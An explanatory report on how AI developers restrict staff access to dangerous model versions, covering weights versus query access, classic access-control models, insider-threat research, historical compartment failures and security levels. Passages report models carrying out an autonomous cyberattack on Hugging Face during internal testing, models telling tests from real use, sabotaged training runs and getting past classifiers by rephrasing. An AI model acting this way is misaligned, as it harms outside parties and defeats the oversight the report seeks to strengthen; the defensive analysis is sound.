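# How large technology companies restrict internal access to dangerous AI capabilities

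## Models, versions and users inside a large technology company

Internal access control for AI is the set of rules and technical barriers that determine which of a company's employees, contractors, product teams and software systems may use a model it has built, which version they may use, and for what purpose. Companies have long made such decisions about source code and customer records. AI models became a separate problem once some of them acquired dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Many of these abilities are dual-use. For example, the ability to find flaws in a program can help its owner fix them or an attacker exploit them.

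Two kinds of company build the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI are specialised labs whose main business is AI models. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon build models alongside search engines, social networks, office software or cloud services. The specialised labs have published most of what outsiders know about internal access, but their practices may not apply to a company with dozens of products.

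### One training run, many versions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. California's act on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The act also defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. The weights are, for practical purposes, the model itself, and anyone with a copy of this very large file of learned numbers can run or alter it.

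Developers make such a model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. In pre-training, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train the model on a huge collection of text, images and other data. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is unrefined. In post-training, staff refine it by training it on chosen examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Part of this work is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Finally, engineers add other software around the model, often including a blocking classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and stops those it classifies as dangerous.

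A company that saves copies of a model during training ends up with several versions of it. These include the base model, the safeguarded version that the public sees, and fine-tunes, which are versions trained further on additional data, perhaps for a single product. There may also be a "helpful-only" version, which complies with all requests because it never had refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions both a helpful-only version and a series of "snapshots" from different points in training.

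Two versions of a model can have identical weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. Fable, which anyone can buy, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of internal models, describes how OpenAI, by contrast, created a new set of weights for GPT-5.4 Cyber by fine-tuning GPT-5.4 for more skill at security work and fewer restrictions. A permission that names only "the model" is therefore too vague to be of much use. It needs to specify both the weights and the safeguards that must be on.

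The same essay lists other types of model that outsiders rarely hear of. Some companies build models purely for internal tasks such as monitoring. Researchers also deliberately train "model organisms" to misbehave so that others can study the misbehaviour. They also fine-tune models on dangerous material to learn how much harm a thief or malicious customer could do with a model.

### Holding the weights and sending queries

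Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on any suitable machine, without logs or filters, and can retrain it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that because many safeguards are in the weights, an adversary who obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the result at scale. A stolen copy would have the same properties as a model published for download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall such a model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring its use.

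Someone who can only send queries to a model has much less access than someone who has its weights. The queries go through a web page or an API (a channel through which programs send requests), and the weights stay on the company's machines. The company can log requests, filter them, cap their number or cut the user off. Users can still copy some of the model's capability through its answers. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the same report notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

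Employees often have rights that lie between these two. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal users can sometimes change a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each request), its behavioural guidelines or its connections to other tools. Outside customers usually get a fixed interface with limited permissions. The right to fine-tune goes further, because fine-tuning produces new weights. Companies with careful access controls sort these rights into tiers.

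### One model's path through an imaginary company

Imagine a company called Calder. It has a research lab, a shared serving platform (the pool of machines that runs models for the whole company), a search engine, a cloud business that rents computing to other firms, and several hundred outside contractors. The lab has just trained a frontier model. Calder records each permission as an entitlement, which lets a named person, team or product use a given version for a given purpose. It has to grant or refuse entitlements at every one of these points:

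1. *The training cluster.* Data engineers, researchers and infrastructure staff all work on the run, and snapshots pile up on its disks. Someone must decide who may read those files. Google has this difficulty in reality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that training by many teams leaves many people with access to the weights. Its first line of defence is least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions the task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts.
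2. *Testing.* Evaluators want the helpful-only version, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The people who measure the danger therefore work with the least protected copy.
3. *Contractors.* Outside workers compare answers and try to provoke bad ones. Anthropic, for one, finds such workers through data work platforms and uses them for safety evaluation and adversarial testing as well as for rating answers. Calder must choose which snapshot they see and through what interface.
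4. *The serving platform.* Copies of the weights now sit on many machines. An engineer who keeps those machines running may be able to reach the files without ever having a reason to ask the model a question. Programs that call the model need entitlements as well.
5. *Everyone's desk.* Staff in every department want the model as a coding and writing assistant. Calder has to settle whether that includes contractors, and whether the filters stay on.
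6. *Search.* The search team wants a smaller, faster fine-tune and would like to train it on its own data. If Calder agrees, there will be new versions in another division's hands, and the lab's safety tests will not have covered them. After launch, the search engine will itself send queries on behalf of millions of strangers.
7. *Cloud.* Sales engineers want to show the model to customers, and customers want to fine-tune it. The cloud business may also carry other developers' models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from late 2026, offers that model through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft; for one of its modes the page lists both an Anthropic-managed and a Google-managed service on Google Cloud. A cloud company in that position has to decide which of its staff can touch a competitor's system.
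8. *Corporate security.* Calder's own defenders ask for a version with the cyber filters off, to hunt for flaws in Calder's software. They have perhaps the best reason of anyone to want it, and they are asking for one of the most dangerous versions in the building.

A specialised lab faces most of these issues too, but a multi-product company faces more of them, mainly because the possibilities multiply. To use invented numbers, a lab with 5 versions, 6 groups of users and 2 purposes would have 60 combinations to allow or forbid, while Calder, with 20 versions, 30 groups and 3 purposes, would have 1,800. Most of these combinations would never come up, but a company that wants no surprises needs a default answer for all of them. The list also keeps changing. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems can be continuously fine-tuned, integrated and forked without the natural checkpoints that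 a public release provides.

The two kinds of company differ in degree, and the labs are gradually becoming more like Calder. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, but the model also powers Claude Security, a code vulnerability scanner available to every Claude Enterprise customer. Those customers get some of the restricted model's ability in a more limited form, and someone had to judge whether it was limited enough.

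### What counts as internal deployment

The standard definition comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". They describe three possible groups of users: the whole company, perhaps including contractors; selected teams or projects; or a handful of people such as the leadership. Internal deployment can last a long time, and they note that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. They say much of their account is speculative because companies disclose so little. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a later legal analysis, keeps the core idea of use only within the provider.

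At Calder, the desk assistant is an internal deployment and the launched search feature is not. But because the definition includes the word "exclusively", a model that Calder both sells and uses to write its own training code seems to fall outside it once the model goes on sale. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject the word for this reason. They count any model that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, model evaluation or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can use it too.

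Apollo's definition still seems the better fit for studying who has access inside a company, since it depends on who can use a system and covers uses far from AI research. It could also cover a publicly sold model that runs inside the company with its filters off. Stix and colleagues count things like prompts and databases, as well as weights, as part of an AI system, so the unfiltered version could be a separate system that only insiders have.

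### Four harms that restriction should prevent

The first is theft of the weights, by an outside attacker or a member of staff. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that as more people gain access, the risk of a leak can increase and its source becomes harder to identify. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a third-party contractor's access. Anthropic had chosen not to make the model generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. The essay does not mention stolen weights, so the episode is better evidence about loosely controlled query access than about theft.

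Insiders can misuse a model without breaking in. Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access causes harm, whether intentionally, carelessly or under coercion. Stix and colleagues suggest that a rogue employee might, for example, use the model directly for harm, divert a next-generation system to private ends, or tamper with a training run so that a hidden flaw persists in later models. These scenarios are hypothetical, but Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could already meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. A helpful-only version of such a model would not refuse an employee who asked for that help.

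Careless use is probably the most ordinary of the four. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2024) distinguishes malicious insiders from careless ones, who paste sensitive data into another company's model. With a powerful in-house model, a careless insider can also write a bad prompt that sends the system after the wrong goal, or reuse a colleague's fine-tune without checking it. This can harm outsiders. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that on 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing. An expert told CBS News, for *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, that events inside frontier companies now clearly affect everyone outside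 them. The attack is only loosely an example of careless use, since the models' own conduct was a large part of what went wrong, but it shows that a model can do damage outside the company before any customer has it.

The last harm is that a few people could secretly use a model to gain power over the company, or over a society that does not know what the model can do. Preventing this conflicts with preventing the other three harms, because a smaller group of users includes fewer people who might steal the model or use it carelessly, but also fewer who might notice secret use. Stix and colleagues argue that giving access only to leadership would leave little or no meaningful oversight.

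### Why a capability is harder to confine than a document

Offices have long confined secret documents, but their methods may not work as well for AI models. A document has fixed contents, so its owner can read it through, decide how sensitive it is, black out a paragraph and number the copies.

None of that works well on a model, partly because its owner does not know everything it contains. Stix and colleagues expect developers to discover some abilities, including harmful ones, only through internal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before deployment. Blacking out dangerous knowledge is also imprecise, because what helps a vaccine researcher overlaps with what helps a poisoner. Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some benign or borderline work to maintain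 a safety margin. A determined user can still sometimes get a forbidden answer by rephrasing the request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

The copies are also hard to count. A fine-tuned model can keep its parent's abilities under a new name, a model distilled from the parent can learn many of them without copying its weights, and a product can make them available to people who have never heard of the underlying model. An employee who needs the model for one task, such as debugging, also gets access to everything else that version will do.

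A model is in a few respects easier to guard than a secret document. An employee who loses query access loses most of what the model provided, whereas someone who has read a document remembers it. The company may also have a log of every request. Because the weights of a frontier model make a very large file, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* suggests using hardware to cap the speed at which data can leave a data centre. These advantages last only while the weights stay on machines that the company controls.

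## Need-to-know rules and what insider research says about them

Terms such as "need-to-know" and "compartment" come from government rules about who may see dangerous information, which long predate AI models. Most of the evidence on how well such rules work comes from intelligence agencies, armed forces, finance and ordinary businesses. Specialised labs and multi-product technology companies are not much like spy agencies, so some of the lessons apply poorly to them.

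### How governments grant access

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a common classification system for US federal agencies. Its three levels depend on how much a leak would probably harm national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Before seeing any classified material, a person must be found eligible by an agency head or their delegate, which is roughly what people mean by a clearance, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The person must also have a need-to-know, which the order defines as a determination that the recipient requires specific classified information to perform or assist in an authorised government function.

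Two analysts with the same Top Secret clearance can therefore have access to different files. The Congressional Research Service (2011), which advises the US Congress, describes the same mix of background checks, agency approval and decisions about which people or offices need particular information. At the time, the system covered sixteen intelligence agencies, one of which reportedly had over 16,000 employees, so it has at least had to operate at the scale of a large company.

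Agencies must establish that a person needs access before they start the clearance paperwork. At Calder, the imaginary company, the same rule would stop a manager from getting forty people approved for a cyber model just in case a project came up.

Some information gets further protection through a special access programme. Officials may create one when a law requires it, or when specific information faces an exceptional threat and the normal rules for its classification level are not enough. Unless the President authorises someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies may do so, including the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General. They must keep the number of programmes to a minimum, keep the membership of each reasonably small, and review each one every year. An oversight office at the National Archives also has a right of access, although an agency head can limit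 this to the office's director for the most sensitive programmes. A helpful-only version of a frontier model might suit similar treatment. Oversight access would matter as much as the small membership, because of the risk that members would use the model secretly.

The same order also limits secrecy. Agencies must make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three conditions. An official in significant doubt about the right classification level must choose the lower one, and staff who think a classification is wrong are expected to challenge it. A company that copied only the restrictions would leave out rules that government agencies are supposed to follow.

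### Labels for people and labels for models

Computers shared by people with different clearances needed a way to apply these rules automatically. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) gave both users and data a level and a set of need-to-know categories. They wrote for military and government systems that held files and programs, but the scheme is general enough to try on AI models.

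A label is a pair (n, C), where n is a level and C is a set of categories. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its set contains every category in the other's set:

(a, A) dominates (b, B) if and only if a ≥ b and A ⊇ B.

A user may read an object only if the user's label dominates the object's label, meaning that the user's level is at least as high and the user's categories include all of the object's. Suppose Calder uses levels 1 to 3 and the categories "bio" and "cyber". A biologist with the label (2, {bio}) asks to use a model that finds software flaws, labelled (2, {cyber}). The biologist's level is high enough, but the system refuses the request because {bio} does not contain {cyber}. Promoting the biologist to (3, {bio}) would not help. Someone with the label (3, {bio, cyber}) could use the model.

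Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for access. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), a tutorial, describes a version in which the system also checks a table of what each user may do with each object. This table corresponds to Calder's entitlements. Entitlements decide who gets access within the outer limit set by labels, which no manager can waive.

The second rule is that a program may write only to objects whose labels dominate its own. Sandhu illustrates why this is needed. Tom lets Dick read a private file but does not want Harry to see it. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and it secretly copies the file to a place that Harry can read. Tom's permissions do not prevent this. If Tom and Dick work at the Secret level and Harry does not, the second rule does, because a program that has read Secret material cannot write anywhere Harry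 can read. At Calder, a training job that has read a restricted model could not save its results to an open folder.

A new object made from two others takes their join, which is the higher of the two levels together with all the categories from both. Say a Calder team takes the flaw-finding model, (2, {cyber}), and trains it further on a biology dataset labelled (3, {bio}). The fine-tune's label is

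(max(2, 3), {cyber} ∪ {bio}) = (3, {cyber, bio}).

Neither the engineer who supplied the model, at (2, {cyber}), nor the biologist who prepared the data, at (3, {bio}), can use the result. This restriction may well be right, since the new model could combine two dangerous abilities that nobody has tested together. It is also awkward, because the two people who best understand the original model and the data cannot examine the new model.

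### Why labels climb

A join can raise a label or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, so each round of fine-tuning on restricted data can shrink the group of people allowed to use the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of Calder's researchers hold level 3, and one in five of them holds any given category, independently of the other categories. Then 60 people can use a level-3 biology model, and 12 can use the fine-tune above. If a third team adds restricted chemistry data, two or three people remain. Real categories would overlap more than that, because people who work on one danger often work on another, but the group would still shrink.

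Paper documents have this problem too. An Obama administration executive order requires anyone who summarises classified sources to carry their markings into the new document. *Multilateral Security*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's 2008 security engineering textbook, gives the example of a report drawn from "Secret Desert Storm" and "Top Secret Umbra" sources. In theory, only a reader who has Top Secret clearance and belongs to both the Desert Storm and Umbra groups may open it. Each combination of codewords creates a new compartment, and some intelligence agencies had more than a million active ones.

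An organisation can use only a few of the labels its scheme allows. Sandhu cites a scheme based on common military practice that used only 21 of the 1,024 labels possible with 4 levels and 8 categories (4 × 2⁸). Calder could similarly reserve categories for the two or three abilities it is most concerned about.

The other way out is to lower a label by hand. McLean (1987), in a critique of Bell and LaPadula's definition of security, noted that a model which never allowed labels to change would be too restrictive. If labels can change, security depends heavily on who may change them and on what evidence, and the dominance test covers neither. To lower the label on a fine-tune, someone would first need a reliable record of which models and data went into it, and would then have to show by testing that the dangerous ability was gone.

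The writing rule is even harder to apply to a model's answers. Applied strictly, it would put the label (3, {cyber, bio}) on everything the fine-tune produced, including a corrected spelling mistake. No company could run a coding assistant that way. Sandhu mentions, as an exception to the ordinary scheme, an arrangement in which information may pass from a high level to a low one only through a "sanitizing process". A blocking classifier does roughly this when a company lets ordinary staff query a dangerous model. For this type of access, which is the most common, the mathematics guarantees very little, and safety depends on an imperfect classifier.

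The writing rule also lets a person with a low label write to an object with a high one, since this doesn't pass secrets downwards. Under this rule, almost anyone at Calder would be able to add training data to its most restricted model. Sandhu notes that some systems prevent this by allowing programs to write only at their own level. A company worried about staff tampering with training runs would want that stricter rule, or a separate set of labels for who may alter a model.

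### Keeping rivals' models apart

These labels fix in advance what each person may see. That suits secrets with one owner, but works less well when a firm holds the secrets of several competitors. Brewer and Nash proposed a different rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), modelled on financial firms, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor.

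The rule sorts companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies. A new analyst can open any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can never open Oil Company B's, but can still open a bank's. Because permission depends on what a person has already opened, the system has to record every access. It must also track access by person rather than by account, because someone with two logins could otherwise open files from two companies in the same class.

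Large cloud businesses have much the same problem when they host other developers' AI models. Suppose Calder's cloud division runs models for two rivals, Ash and Birch. Ash, Birch and Calder's own lab form one conflict class with three members. An engineer who has looked inside Ash's deployment to fix a fault can no longer look inside Birch's, or at the lab's unreleased work. Brewer and Nash prove that the minimum number of people needed to cover everything equals the size of the largest class, so Calder needs at least three. If each model needs five people for round-the-clock cover, Calder needs fifteen.

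Their writing rule is stricter. No one who can read one client's confidential data may write to another client's files. Otherwise, one person could copy Ash's secrets into a hospital's files, where someone who works for both Birch and the hospital could read them. Under this rule, an engineer who served both Ash and the hospital could read both clients' files but not write to either. Calder would probably have to assign each engineer to a single client, at least for work that touches weights or customer data.

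Brewer and Nash make an exception for sanitised information, which can circulate freely once the company it came from is hidden. They assume there is enough data to prevent anyone from working out the origin. That may be reasonable with dozens of oil companies but probably not with three developers of frontier models, because an anonymised chart of chip usage that matches neither Calder nor Birch must belong to Ash.

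A bigger difference is that Calder competes with its own clients, whereas a bank advising two oil companies does not usually produce oil itself. Ash's wall therefore excludes everyone who has worked in Calder's lab from the start, along with any executive who gets detailed reports from both the lab and the cloud division. The rule can keep engineers apart fairly well but cannot do much about a chief executive, so a rival might reasonably prefer technical barriers that stop anyone at Calder from reading its weights. According to *Multilateral Security*, firms in practice mostly ran these walls by hand, for example by having consultants keep a sanitised record of past clients and report conflicts themselves.

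### What insider research measures

All these rules assume that legitimate users are a serious source of harm. CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has gathered cases of malicious insider activity at US organisations since 2001. Its *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* describes a collection of more than 700 cases, which cover sabotage of computer systems, fraud, theft of intellectual property and espionage. A US court found the insider guilty in every case.

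That standard of proof makes the cases reliable but the sample unrepresentative. It leaves out insiders who were never caught and those whose employers let them go quietly to avoid publicity. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) lists similar limits for its own statistics, which cover only malicious insiders in domestic incidents with public information, mostly from federal criminal courts. Such a collection can help investigators see how people commit these crimes, but it cannot show what share of employees turn against their employer because it has no count of those who did not.

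Careless staff appear mainly in surveys. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 1,004 technology and security professionals at 278 organisations for a 2022 report, as SoS-VO's *Insider Hacks Exfiltrate Five Times As Many Records* recounts. The total came to 6,803 incidents, or about 24 per organisation. ASIS International's *How Much Do Insider Threat Incidents Cost Companies?* gives the breakdown:

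| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Negligence by employees or contractors | 56% |
| Criminal or malicious insiders | 26% |
| Theft of a user's login details | 18% |

The proportions seem fairly stable. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, later reported 55 per cent for negligence and about a quarter for malicious insiders. It also reported higher annual costs from negligence ($7.2 million) than from malice ($4.8 million).

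Proofpoint, which sells security products, sponsored the 2022 report, so its figures deserve some caution. Every organisation in the sample had already suffered at least one insider incident, so the survey does not measure how common such incidents are among companies in general. The categories also depend on what security staff believed had happened. Even so, the figures would have to be very wrong for negligence to be a minor cause. This matters a good deal for Calder, because background checks are aimed at the quarter of incidents that involve malice. Removing access that people do not need should help with all three causes, because a careless employee or a stolen password can expose only what the account can reach.

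Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) counts former employees, temporary staff, contractors and trusted business partners as insiders, along with people who cause harm by accident. It also argues that insiders' goodwill is essential to minimizing deliberate harm. A drawback of strict compartments, then, is that a company that treats its researchers as suspects may lose some of the loyalty that was protecting it. Nobody in these samples has measured how much.

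A more basic gap is that none of this work compares organisations that enforce need-to-know with similar ones that do not. The case for the rule rests on history and on the simple argument that fewer people with access means fewer who can misuse it.

### Compartments that held and compartments that failed

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of successful compartmentalisation. It employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom knew only their own task. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, and he had both clearance and a need to know them. Need-to-know rules reduce the number of people who can betray a secret, but they don't stop someone whose job requires knowing it. A frontier lab faces the same risk from the researchers who train its models, and for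 them, controls on copying and on acting alone probably matter more than another layer of permission.

Compartments also caused a safety problem inside the project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know what their material was for and were storing it in ways that risked a nuclear accident. Feynman had to persuade the authorities to let them learn enough physics to handle it safely. At Calder, an engineer on the serving platform who does not know that a snapshot lacks refusal training might connect it to the wrong product. People who handle a dangerous model need to know what kind of danger it poses, even if they never need to use it.

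*Multilateral Security* describes how the British and Americans protected Ultra, their wartime decrypts of German messages. They gave access to a small list of people and never put any of them at risk of capture. Before attacking a convoy that Ultra had revealed, they would send a plane to "spot" it so that the Germans would have another explanation for the attack. The secret survived because the Allies controlled how the information was used as well as who could read it.

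Before Pearl Harbor, by contrast, American codebreakers' results reached too few people. In a critique of its own compartments, the CIA (1977) attributed the intelligence failure in no small part to the mishandling of compartmented intelligence. A June 1941 agreement named only nine recipients for decrypted communications. The commanders in Hawaii did not regularly receive the Japanese messages, and nobody combined them with information from other sources. Calder would make a comparable mistake if a few people in the lab knew that a new model could break into the company's own software, but the security team that could repair the software did not.

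By the 1970s, the CIA's compartments had grown so much that 86 per cent of all employees had approval for the largest one, communications intelligence. Among 163 staff who answered a questionnaire, 73 per cent said nobody had denied them codeword information. But interviews with people who worked closely with the system found that some employees collected clearances as status symbols, and many believed that admission to a compartment entitled them to everything inside it. Analysts who were denied access turned to personal contacts instead. No central office could confirm which approvals a given person held. The sample was not random and the study is almost fifty years old, but these habits do not seem unique to intelligence agencies. Any company that gives early access to an exciting model should expect staff to want it for the prestige.

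Letting approvals pile up can be disastrous. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had gained access to many compartments through seniority, long service and a post in counterintelligence. According to *Multilateral Security*, this let him betray almost the entire US agent network in Russia. The same chapter describes how the US Navy tried to keep its ships in separate compartments but gave up, because any ship might have to sail anywhere at short notice. All 800 ships ended up with the same cipher keys, which the Walker spy ring sold to the Russians. In both cases, compartments existed on paper but had been eroded for convenience. Ending access when a person changes jobs would deal with the first problem. The second is harder, because a serving platform that can run any model on any machine is convenient in the same way as a fleet with one set of keys.

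The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, found in 2004 that agencies had held separate pieces of the plot without putting them together, a complaint also made about Pearl Harbor. It criticised need-to-know for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and called for incentives to share. Agencies then shared more information. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from a classified network and gave them to WikiLeaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered systems for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of its documents.

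The Manning and Snowden leaks, often blamed on an overcorrection toward sharing, also show that sharing information and letting people copy it in bulk are different permissions. An analyst in Iraq might have had good reason to look up some cables but hardly any reason to copy a quarter of a million. AI companies can make the same separation by letting staff query a model without giving them its weights. Snowden's case is more directly relevant because he was a systems administrator, as are the engineers who keep Calder's serving machines running.

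The 9/11 Commission's point about prediction applies more strongly to models than to documents. Because Calder does not know everything its model can do, a strict need-to-know rule will prevent some valuable uses that nobody thought to request. Calder could reduce this problem by requiring staff to show a need only for versions with a dangerous capability, and leaving the safeguarded version open to most staff.

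Restrictions on AI models can also become outdated sooner than restrictions on classified documents. Under the Obama administration's order, an official who classifies a document sets a date for its release, normally within ten years and in most cases no later than twenty-five. A restriction on a model may become unnecessary within months, once a competitor sells the same ability to the public. It may also prove too loose if a researcher finds a dangerous skill in a model that thousands of employees already use. Calder could then cut off their access the same afternoon, provided it knew which employees had access.

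## Limiting which employees can hold or query a model

A company can cut off access quickly only if there is a single path to each model and the company records who uses it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, has the most detailed public list of controls for such a path. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, so the list is good evidence of what informed people think companies should do but much weaker evidence of what any company does.

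### From login to expiry

If an engineer at Calder wants to use the restricted model that finds software flaws, the system must first verify who they are. RAND's second level of security calls for a hardware key, a physical device that someone with a stolen password would not have. Users must touch the key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check.

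The engineer must also belong to an approved group. At RAND's lowest level, a company defines a few roles, such as engineering or human resources, and gives each the least access it needs. These roles are too broad for a dangerous model, since "engineering" at Calder means thousands of people. Even the second level allows access to the whole relevant development team. Calder's entitlements would have to define a smaller group, and may also have to account for contractor status or, where export law applies, nationality.

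The engineer then states a purpose. This does little to stop a liar, since anyone can type a plausible sentence into a form, but it is more useful afterwards, when a reviewer can compare the purpose with the log. An engineer who asked for the model to test Calder's payment software, and then spent an evening using it on another company's servers, would have to explain why.

At RAND's second level, employees must also do sensitive work on the company's internal network or through an encrypted connection to it, and the system blocks devices that lack recent security updates. The third level adds dedicated machines for handling weights.

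Most staff only need to send queries to a model. RAND argues that few uses require free access to the full weights, and at its third security level, even people authorised to work with the weights must use software that makes copying difficult. A researcher who wanted to fine-tune a model would submit the data and settings, and the system would train the new version and keep both sets of weights on its servers. In an undated talk, *Security*, however, Lisa Thiergart said that developers at AI labs sometimes still stored weights on their own research hardware and laptops. This would fail even RAND's second level, which allows weights only on servers.

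A limit on outbound data defends against someone who gets past the interface. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If Calder's file is 2 terabytes and the connection out of its storage carries 1 megabyte a second, copying the file takes 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. A public service that sends 100 bytes of text a second to each of a million users needs 100 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the file in under six hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Each side may be right about different machines, because a low cap is workable for a research cluster with few users but would stop a busy public service from serving all of its users.

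Access to the weights themselves should follow a two-person rule, which requires a second authorised person to approve or take part in the action. RAND calls this multiparty authorisation and introduces it at its third security level.

Finally, access should end unless someone renews it. In a 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure, OpenAI described a system that works this way. Staff request access through an internal service called AccessManager, access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from more than one person, and permissions for sensitive resources expire after a set time. Expiry can prevent the slow build-up of access that Aldrich Ames exploited, but only if the people renewing access review each request.

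### RAND's five levels and Google's "Level 2+"

RAND defines each security level by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of the access controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Predefined roles, access logs, login with two factors |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, hardware keys, logs that nobody can edit |
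| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interface-only access, multiparty authorisation, a cap on queries per login |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, storage on an isolated network |

Level 2 does not cover insider threats, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that announces "Level 2 security" is therefore promising little protection against its own staff. RAND thought Level 5 impossible in 2024, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an early attempt to turn it into requirements that a data centre could meet.

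The experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. One dispute was over how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without cutting this number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease the conflict by letting more people work with a model without being able to copy it.

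Among the multi-product companies, Google has tied its policy most openly to this scheme. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the goals of RAND's levels, though not the specific measures, and adds a "Security Level 2+". This starts from Level 2 and adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced attackers other than states. The added measures may include:

- dedicated insider risk teams
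- background checks and identity verification for people with sensitive access
- review of training data for signs of tampering
- sealed-off environments for processing untrusted inputs
- tests that simulate well-resourced attackers
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

That list does not include a two-person rule. Measures to prevent "unilateral access" appear only at Level 3, which Google recommends once a model has substantially accelerated AI development. For models that reach its capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google recommends Level 2+. At that minimum, one engineer acting alone might be able to access the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, though Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the minimum.

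Its reasoning is that the people who would gain most from such a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to manage a serious theft. This is plausible for outsiders but less convincing for insiders, because an employee who already has access needs few resources. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment.

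An employee could also misuse a model without stealing anything. Google currently judges that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal with this effectively and that nothing more is required. That may well be right, but the framework gives no figures to support it. Google could start by reporting how many employees can query a version without safeguards.

### What other companies disclose

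Anthropic, a specialised lab, said in May 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to model weights and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect the same month, counted employees among the users its deployment safeguards had to cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, commits the company to sharing unredacted reports on catastrophic risk with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones with all "regular-clearance" staff. The phrase implies that some staff have a different clearance. Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by insiders.

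The policy's strictest proposal about staff is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, even malicious insiders with the highest access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. A company would probably need internal usage rules that nobody, including its chief executive, could get around. This is one of the few company proposals that would also limit secret use by leaders.

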